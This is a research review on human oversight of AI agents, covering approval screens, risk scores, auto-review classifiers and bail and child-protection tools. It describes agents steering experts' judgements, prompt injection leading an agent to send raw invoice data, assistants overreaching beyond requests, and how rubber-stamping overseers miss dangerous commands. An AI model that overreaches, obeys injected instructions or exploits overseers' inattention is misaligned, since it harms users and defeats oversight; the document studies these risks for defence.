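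People also seem to resist an AI's arguments less than another person's. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so arguing with it is pointless. If overseers feel the same way about a tool's rationale, they may not think of the objections they would have raised to a colleague.

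Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This is a particular concern when the agent requesting approval also explains why its action is safe.

### Experts who adopted an agent's arguments

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, showed that honest reasons can also sway people. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professionals who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data. Each worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

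*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. Another was whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produced. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other one.

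The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Experience didn't reliably reduce that influence. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that analysts switched in 60% of the cases where they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed. But the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

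The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the four coin flips that set its earlier preferences were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An overseer who reviews only an agent's last action could miss this kind of influence, because the agent's earlier suggestions may already have determined that action.

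Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. It isn't possible to tell from their explanations whether they found the arguments convincing or just went along with them.

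Reasons pose a particular risk because people can repeat them as their own. If a firm requires its overseers to write a sentence justifying each approval, an overseer who reads "these drafts are duplicates" can write "approved because the drafts are duplicates" without opening a file. The firm's records would then appear to contain two independent judgements when they contain only the tool's. A score is harder to reuse, since "approved because the tool gave it 0.1%" shows that the judgement came from the tool.

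The trial can't show how much of the 86% was due to the reasons, however, because every agent argued for its option. A recommendation without arguments might have been just as effective, especially since the agent was also writing the code and accepting its suggestion was the easiest way to continue. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need a group of analysts who got only the recommendation, and perhaps another who got the agent's confidence in each option.

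The 86% figure also does not measure overreliance as defined here, because neither option was wrong. The analysts had less reason to resist the agent than an overseer who is about to lose a customer database. They were also new to farming as a subject, and worked on one task with artificial data. Following the agent may even have been sensible overall. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. If the two groups of analysts were otherwise similar, the agent improved the technical work of those who used it while also steering their judgement.

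Agents have preferences even when researchers don't assign them one by coin flip. When told to favour neither side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Many teams using one model could therefore make the same judgement calls and take their agreement as confirmation. Two overseers who read the same tool's rationale are in a similar position, so a second approval adds less protection than it seems to.

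Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) treats the result as a problem for human oversight. The researchers suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. For the old drafts, the overseer might have to choose "approve" or "refuse" before seeing the tool's report.

Committing to an answer first can make people stick with a wrong one. When a quiz team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AIs agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. An overseer who had already chosen "approve" might read the report mainly for confirmation. Having overseers choose first would also add a step to every prompt, which is practical for the few actions that could destroy a customer database but not for 200 commands a day.

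## Experiments and usage data on people approving AI agents' actions

Most people in the experiments so far judged things like census records, exam questions or icy roads. In a smaller group of studies, nearly all from 2026, people did something close to an overseer's real task, accepting or refusing an agent's proposed action or finished work. These studies are the most direct evidence on oversight, but few changed the form of a report while keeping its content the same.

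### Four approval screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless until someone connects them with the agent's earlier actions. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

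Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens:

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the action's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of consequences. For the invoices, it began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The screen highlighted the events behind the statement, and the reviewer could open them.

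Each person decided on six harmless actions and six forbidden ones, which made 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
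| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

Approvals of forbidden actions fell by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, while approvals of harmless actions fell by 6 points. So people became better at telling the two apart and a little more cautious.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Only the last step, from the event log to the linked consequences, changed just the form of the report, and its effect is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 forbidden actions with the event log and 29 of 120 with the linked consequences. Each screen had only 20 users, so two careless people in one group could account for much of that gap. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked consequences reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the range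 that probably contains the true effect) from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the linked consequences helped.

The statement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such forbidden actions with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

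None of the four screens showed a score or a verdict. The software behind the fourth screen classified each action as "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", but the researchers left this verdict out so that both groups would have the same information. The linked statement most resembles a free-text reason, but it gives facts without drawing a conclusion. For the shared drive, such a screen might show the user's request to "delete the duplicates" and add that 14 files in this folder have no other copy. The overseer would still have to notice that the deletion goes beyond the request.

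Every statement the volunteers saw was also correct, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance. In a separate test, the software caught 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for the other 6. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment that shows people wrong or incomplete statements and measures how many they catch.

Half of the actions in the experiment were forbidden, a far larger share than an overseer would meet. If the same error rates held for 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, the linked screen would prevent about 15 harmful approvals compared with the bare prompt. It would also cause about 580 more needless refusals and take about 47 hours longer to read. If a wrong approval loses 49 hours and a needless refusal loses one, as with the old drafts without a backup, the linked screen saves about 128 hours overall. With the backup, a wrong approval loses only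 4 hours, and the linked screen wastes more than 560 hours overall. These figures are only illustrative, because people would probably refuse fewer harmless actions if they rarely met harmful ones. Still, they suggest keeping the detailed screen for actions that are hard to undo or that a tool has already flagged.

Incident reports also suggest that approval prompts often lack the facts people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In another 80 or so, the user had turned on automatic approval and saw no prompt. Incident reports leave out the cases where a prompt worked, so they can't show how many accidents a better prompt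 would prevent.

### When the prompt itself is the verdict

Some oversight tools estimate the risk of each action and ask a person for approval only when the estimate is above a threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the code editor Cursor among them. The prompt itself is then the verdict that the action is risky, as with Visual Studio Code's Assisted permissions.

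*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people respond to such prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for one day of emails, errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were "overreach", actions that went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

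One group decided on all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had already screened the actions, allowing eight and escalating ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance that determined which actions the assistant could take.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared |
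|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model screens first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Because of the screening, overreach accounted for 70% of the second group's prompts, compared with 39% for people who saw every action. Anyone who realised this should have refused more often, but the second group approved slightly more of the overreach.

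This is only weak evidence that verdicts without reasons don't work. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, and the margins of error on similar comparisons in the same study are 11 or 12 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. The prompts also described each action in the same neutral words for every group, without a verdict such as "high risk" or "outside your request". The instructions told the second group that the assistant would ask about actions it was "unsure about", which doesn't sound like a warning. The group also wasn't told how accurate the model was. Since no group saw the model's reasons, the experiment can't show whether reasons would have led to more refusals.

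Overreach isn't always harmful, either. In the first two groups, 84–88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, and many may have been glad of the call. Far fewer (21% and 30%) approved a public post announcing that they were travelling.

If the result does carry over, an overseer who sees a bare prompt to approve deleting the old drafts may not treat it as a warning. A tool that has detected a problem should at least report that it has, instead of relying on the overseer to infer this from being prompted.

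### Rules that users write in advance

A tool can cite a rule, as in "breaks rule 4", only if someone has written a rule that forbids something. Yan's third group could set such rules. Before the simulated day began, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones each decision to a later prompt, and people approved two-thirds of the overreach at those prompts. After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected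 for the number of comparisons.

Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for reading private information, even though that rule would have blocked nothing useful. Every attempt the assistant made to read private information during the day was overreach. But people didn't know what the assistant would try, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much. Part of the reason could be that the people who objected most to an action had chosen "never", so they didn't see a prompt for it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the automatic blocks as refusals, 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Some people may have felt that the assistant was following their rule by asking. Others changed their minds. In 56 cases, a person who had said before the task that the assistant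 should never do such a thing was then asked to approve it under an "ask" rule. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

For the shared drive, the wording of the firm's policy limits what an oversight tool can report. If rule 4 forbids deletions outside the project folder, the tool can report a breach. If rule 4 only requires the agent to ask first, the tool can report only that the rule applies, and the overseer has to judge the deletion without the tool's help.

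In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) changed the answers people could give, not how risk was reported to them. Sixteen people tried the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow", and a tool called ConLeash that offers narrower permissions, such as always allowing searches within one folder. They chose a version of "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons. ConLeash asks again only when an action goes beyond what the user has already permitted, so users can take each new prompt as a sign that something has changed.

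The researchers also asked participants which they would trust if a model rated an action safe but ConLeash prompted the user about it. All 16 chose ConLeash. The question was hypothetical and ConLeash was the more cautious option, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would treat a "safe" verdict while working.

### A confidence score that rarely asks for help

Yan also built a classifier to apply consequence rules to real software. It reads the name, description and input format of each tool an agent can use, labels what the tool can do, such as delete, send or spend, and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.6, the software prompts the user instead of relying on the label.

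Only 3 of 120 tools fell below that cut-off, although Yan had deliberately included ambiguous ones. On 100 tools not used to write its instructions, the classifier matched the human annotators' main action for 90% and their full set of actions for 69%. Yan then simulated "never" rules, and the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools they covered. Sending the low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of other tools stopped unnecessarily from 4% to 7%.

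The problem may be the cut-off more than the score. If the confidence is calibrated, a cut-off of 0.6 lets the software act on labels with up to a 40% chance of being wrong. That is far too high when a mistake could let an agent delete something irreplaceable. A higher cut-off would catch more mistakes but also produce more prompts.

This number is also the classifier's confidence in its own label, not a probability of harm. It describes a tool rather than an action, so a program that deletes files gets the same label whether the agent uses it on a scratch file or the firm's only copy of a contract. The participants never saw these scores, because Yan had fixed the labels for their 18 actions in advance.

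### Check marks that raise confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review an agent's work after it has finished. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, searches the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether its answers were right. Each reviewed four answers with the ordinary log of the agent's steps and four with a new screen. Half of the answers were wrong.

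The new screen listed the task's requirements and marked each with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. The screen therefore combined verdicts on individual requirements with reasons and evidence.

| | Ordinary log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
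| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new screen instead of 35, which is not a meaningful improvement. They caught errors faster with it, but were more confident when they missed one. All of these estimates are rough. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

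Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. They had added the marks by hand, following the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green check. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" because a check mark leaves no room for doubt. But the new screen differed from the old one in many ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the marks.

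An earlier experiment by the same team, also with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with an agent that lists files, compares their dates and removes the old ones, because each step looks sensible even if the agent has misread the dates.

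These reviewers had several minutes for each answer, and a missed error meant a wrong ticket price. The findings may not all carry over to approving a deletion, which is a quicker decision with more at stake. But a clearer display can probably still make people feel more certain without making them right more often.

People seem to need a lot of help to notice when an agent is working against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and only 2.7% identified it correctly. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because they made it seem more open. The researchers conclude that an effective warning has to interrupt people and make checking easy. In the earlier calculation,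 a reason was also valuable because it made checking easier, by replacing a half-hour search with a five-minute call.

### Planted dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

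Anthropic reports that testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added almost no protection beyond the classifier. The classifier alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. Stopping every command that either the testers refused or the classifier blocked would have raised the total to 943.

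But the testers saw only ordinary prompts, without the classifier's verdict or reasons. The experiment compares people working without the classifier to the classifier working alone, so it doesn't show how the form of a report affects people's decisions. A prompt that added "this deletes the production database, which you didn't ask for" might have led many more people to refuse. Anthropic could have tested this by showing some testers the classifier's verdict, others its reason and others a score.

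Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on habituation to browser warnings. However, each session contained only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain part of the difference.

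The testers may have been less careful than real users because they worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones can be much harder to recognise. Anthropic's post does not give the share of harmless commands that the testers refused, so one of the two error rates needed for a fair comparison is missing.

The programmer Simon Willison (*Simon Willison's Weblog*, 2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through and asks for more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download some "model files" before running its tests. The command looks ordinary, but the download steals the user's data. An overseer couldn't detect this from the command, however clearly the prompt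 displayed it. A useful reason would have to draw on information outside the command, such as the fact that nobody at the firm has ever used the package.

### How people approve actions in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish that. If 0.5% of actions were harmful, a perfect overseer would refuse only those and approve 99.5%. Real users refuse 3%, six times as many. To judge their oversight, we would need to know whether the harmful actions are among those they refuse, and the usage data don't show this.

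Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan before starting a larger task, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent proposes. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language, while a permission prompt interrupts the work to show a command. Either difference could lead people to read plans more carefully. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, which has nothing to do with safety, and most plans probably contain more to disagree with than a single command. The higher rejection rate for plans is a reason to test plain-language descriptions of actions, but it isn't evidence that people would refuse actions described this way at a similar rate.

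Many users see few prompts, and better wording can't help with the ones they have chosen to skip. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these permissions were as broad as the one for "python" commands mentioned earlier. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

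Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least 7 on the 10-point severity scale described earlier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or kind of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions and rely on a model to grade the harm.

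According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its approval requests less closely. Their quick approvals don't always mean inattention, because they may already know what the agent is doing when the prompt appears. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have no systematic record to show them that an approval had been a mistake.

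The information people say they want is close to what the approval rule requires. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible. In the old drafts example, reversibility determines whether the threshold is 2% or 20%. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. A tool that learned from those approvals would let more actions through.

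All of these studies need someone to decide which approvals were wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not risky. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If the reviewers called half of the actions risky, a kappa of 0.52 means that any two of them agreed about 76% of the time. Hossain and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving each scenario an explicit restriction, such as "summary totals only". Real requests, such as "tidy the shared drive", are often less clear, so two careful overseers could reasonably disagree about the same deletion.

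### Which forms of report the studies compared

None of these experiments showed people a probability that an action was harmful, and none compared a stated verdict with a reason for the same action. The table lists what each one varied and which comparisons are missing.

| Study | What it compared | What it did not compare |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | A bare prompt, exact arguments, an event log, and the same log with linked consequences | Scores, verdicts, or statements that were wrong |
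| Yan | Prompts for every action, prompts only for actions that a model escalated, and prompts under user-written rules | Scores, stated verdicts, or reasons |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | An ordinary log, and a log with check marks, assumptions and linked evidence | Scores, or check marks and evidence separately |
| Li, Khabra and colleagues | The usual permission buttons and narrower permissions | Different reports of risk |
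| Li, Dai and colleagues | Security warnings that interrupted people to different degrees | Scores against verdicts or reasons |
| Anthropic, planted commands | People with ordinary prompts, and a classifier without people | People who saw the classifier's verdict, its reason or a score |
| Anthropic, usage data | Approval of commands and approval of plans | The same action described in different ways |

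## Field studies of courts, child protection and software teams

Records of how judges and child-protection workers do their jobs can reveal effects that an hour-long experiment can't, such as fear of blame or a slow return to old habits. These people do the job for years, and may have to answer for releasing someone dangerous or dismissing a serious call. The volunteers in the approval experiments lost nothing if an agent sent the wrong file.

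These records rarely show which form of report works best, because organisations seldom vary the form at random. A court usually introduces a score, a recommendation and new procedures together, so their effects are hard to separate. The records also lack outcomes for one of the two choices. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, or whether a deletion that was refused would have destroyed files someone wanted.

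### A score without a reason in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that two statistical models estimate each child's probability of removal from home and of another report to the hotline. The software ranks these estimates, divides the ranking into 20 equal groups, and displays the highest group number for any child in the call.

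The score is therefore a rank. A 20 means one model placed a child in the riskiest twentieth, not that harm is certain. Staff can use the score to decide which calls to examine first, but they can't compare it with a threshold like the overseer's 2%.

The software adds a verdict to the highest scores. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

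Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as it has capacity for. But they chose different calls. With the tool, they investigated 71% of the calls that qualified for the label, up from 58% of those that would have qualified before.

A software fault then turned some of the models' inputs into zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared these with the scores the models should have given. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

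Staff were less successful at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Some of the mistakenly labelled calls nearly qualified for the label, so some of those investigations may have been sensible. Below the highest scores, though, staff showed little sign of recognising overestimates.

Staff may have reached these decisions without noticing that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the information the models had received as zeros. Someone who gave the score little weight would have investigated many of the same families. But the mix of calls that staff investigated did change, which suggests they didn't ignore the score completely, so they were probably combining it with what they knew. An overseer can do the same only if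 they have another source of information, such as the access log for the shared drive.

The tool gave no reason for its scores and didn't display the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a reason could have changed the result in two ways. Staff who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family they knew well might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The same could happen on the shared drive if the tool failed to read the access log and reported that nobody had opened the folder. An overseer might question a wrong score of 0.1% but accept a specific false fact as conclusive.

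The county's staff had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. People who have had the score since they started work may be less able to judge calls without it.

Kawakami, Cheng and colleagues later interviewed the county's hotline staff, who wanted to know more about which factors produced a score. The staff also said that the models predict events over the following years, while they were first concerned with whether the child was safe now. Listing the factors would not solve that second problem, because even a well-explained score can predict something other than what the reader has to judge.

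### Adding a recommendation in Kentucky

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must post money, known as bail, to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has used risk tools for these decisions since 1976. In the version used from March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*.

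In June 2011 a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already see the risk levels, and the method of calculating them stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common in cases where the recommendation changed, compared with high-risk cases, where it did not. Part of that increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the border between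 moderate and high risk.

Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that such a person is low risk, so the recommendation probably influenced decisions in some way other than by giving judges new information.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with whoever designed it if the defendant commits a crime. This matches the theoretical model described earlier, in which a report changes what the decision-maker wants as well as what they believe.

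Blame can make an overseer's threshold better or worse. Without a backup, a wrong approval loses 49 hours and the right threshold is 2%. Suppose an overseer fears blame so much that a wrong approval feels like a loss of 99 hours. Their threshold falls to 1%, so they needlessly refuse a deletion with a 1.5% chance of harm. The tool then adds "recommended: allow" because the risk is below the firm's 10% cutoff. Sharing the blame makes a wrong approval feel like a loss of only 24 hours, which raises the overseer's threshold to 4%. They now correctly approve the deletion at 1.5%, but would also wrongly approve one at 3%.

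Albright measured how much the recommendation changed decisions, not whether it improved them. People can follow mistaken recommendations too. In a Maryland study that Albright cites, errors in calculating sentencing guidelines changed the sentences that judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues, describing the same study, say judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

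The effect of a recommendation may also fade. Albright's data end in 2013, but Megan Stevenson, the first to study the Kentucky policy, reported in 2018 that its effects wore off as judges returned to their previous habits. A few weeks' trial of an oversight tool could easily miss such a decline.

Judges also differ in how often they follow pretrial tools. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a consensus that this variation is a large part of why the tools have had disappointing effects. An earlier study by Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The same rating can therefore lead to different treatment depending on the judge and the defendant's race.

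*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments (2025)*, based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny who selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions. An overseer could similarly cite a 7% risk score when refusing a colleague's request and omit the same score when approving a friend's. To find out whether its overseers use the scores, a firm has to compare scores with decisions across all cases, because written justifications will mention scores only when they support the decision.

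### Two trials that gave judges everything at once

The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, combines all three forms of report. It scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula converts these into a recommendation, which is a verdict. The printout also lists the defendant's age and the criminal history behind the scores, and these facts work like a reason that the judge can check.

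Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested a risk assessment printout in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the printout if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. In the first 1,891 cases, the printout had little overall effect. The judge released 705 of 948 people on a signed promise to return when the printout was provided, and 705 of 943 when it was withheld.

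Those equal totals hid a change. The later paper *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation, including when the judge hadn't seen it.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
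| Cash bail | Release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often with the printout. Some decisions became more lenient and others stricter, and the two shifts cancelled out. The judge's error rate did not change. The recommendations were often wrong, and following them in every case would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made alone. In particular, it would have meant imposing bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released.

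A second trial, in Utah, had a larger effect. Judges there decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from the trial. When the assessment recommended release, judges who had not seen it imposed cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who had. Cash bail against a recommendation of release made up 52.7% of all cases without the assessment and 46.1% with it. Judges who saw the assessment released 23.6% of people without bail, compared with 18.3% for those who did not.

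The Utah judges may have been easier to influence because they had less information from other sources, but the two places differ in too many ways to be sure. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how bad it is to impose bail needlessly. Imai, Shin and colleagues find that the worse this is considered to be, the better decisions made with the assessment generally look.

Each trial compared the full package with nothing, so neither can show whether the judges responded to the scores, the recommendation or the facts. The Kentucky result makes the recommendation a plausible cause, but it came from another state and another tool. The trials do show that giving people all three forms doesn't guarantee better decisions.

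### Measuring mistakes when refused requests have no outcome

Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could help a firm test its oversight tool on real work. Because refused deletions have no outcome, the firm can't count the overseers' needless refusals directly. But it can write their total mistakes as:

mistakes = harmful actions approved + (all harmless actions − harmless actions approved)

The only unknown is the number of harmless actions. If the firm randomly assigns each request a form of report, that number should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the firm subtracts one group's mistakes from the other's.

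In Wisconsin, 211 of the 705 people the judge released without the printout were later involved in a new crime and 494 were not. With the printout, the figures were 202 and 503. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by the size of each group gives −30.0% without the printout and −31.8% with it. The judge's error rate for new crimes was therefore about 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout, but the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way. The calculation does not give the error rate itself, which could be high or low in both groups.

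A firm can also weight harmful approvals and needless refusals differently. Suppose overseers of the shared drive see scores for 1,000 requests and reasons for another 1,000. They approve 940 requests with scores, of which 6 prove harmful, and 930 with reasons, of which 3 prove harmful. With reasons, they approve three fewer harmful requests and refuse about seven more harmless ones. Without backups, preventing a harmful approval saves 49 hours and a needless refusal loses one, so reasons save 3 × 49 − 7 = 140 hours.

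These numbers are too small to rule out luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of harmful actions approved, a firm would need about 170 harmful actions in each group. If one action in 200 is harmful, the firm would need more than 33,000 requests for each form of report. A large software company could collect that many, but most firms could not.

The method also requires the report to affect the outcome only through the overseer's decision. Imai and colleagues designed both trials so that defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen the assessment. An oversight tool would break this condition if it also sent its reason to the agent, because the agent might then carry out even an approved action more carefully.

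### Codex, where the reason goes to the agent

OpenAI's Auto-review, the second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, has produced the most detailed published record of an oversight tool's reasons in everyday use. According to Trębacz and colleagues, sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

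- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
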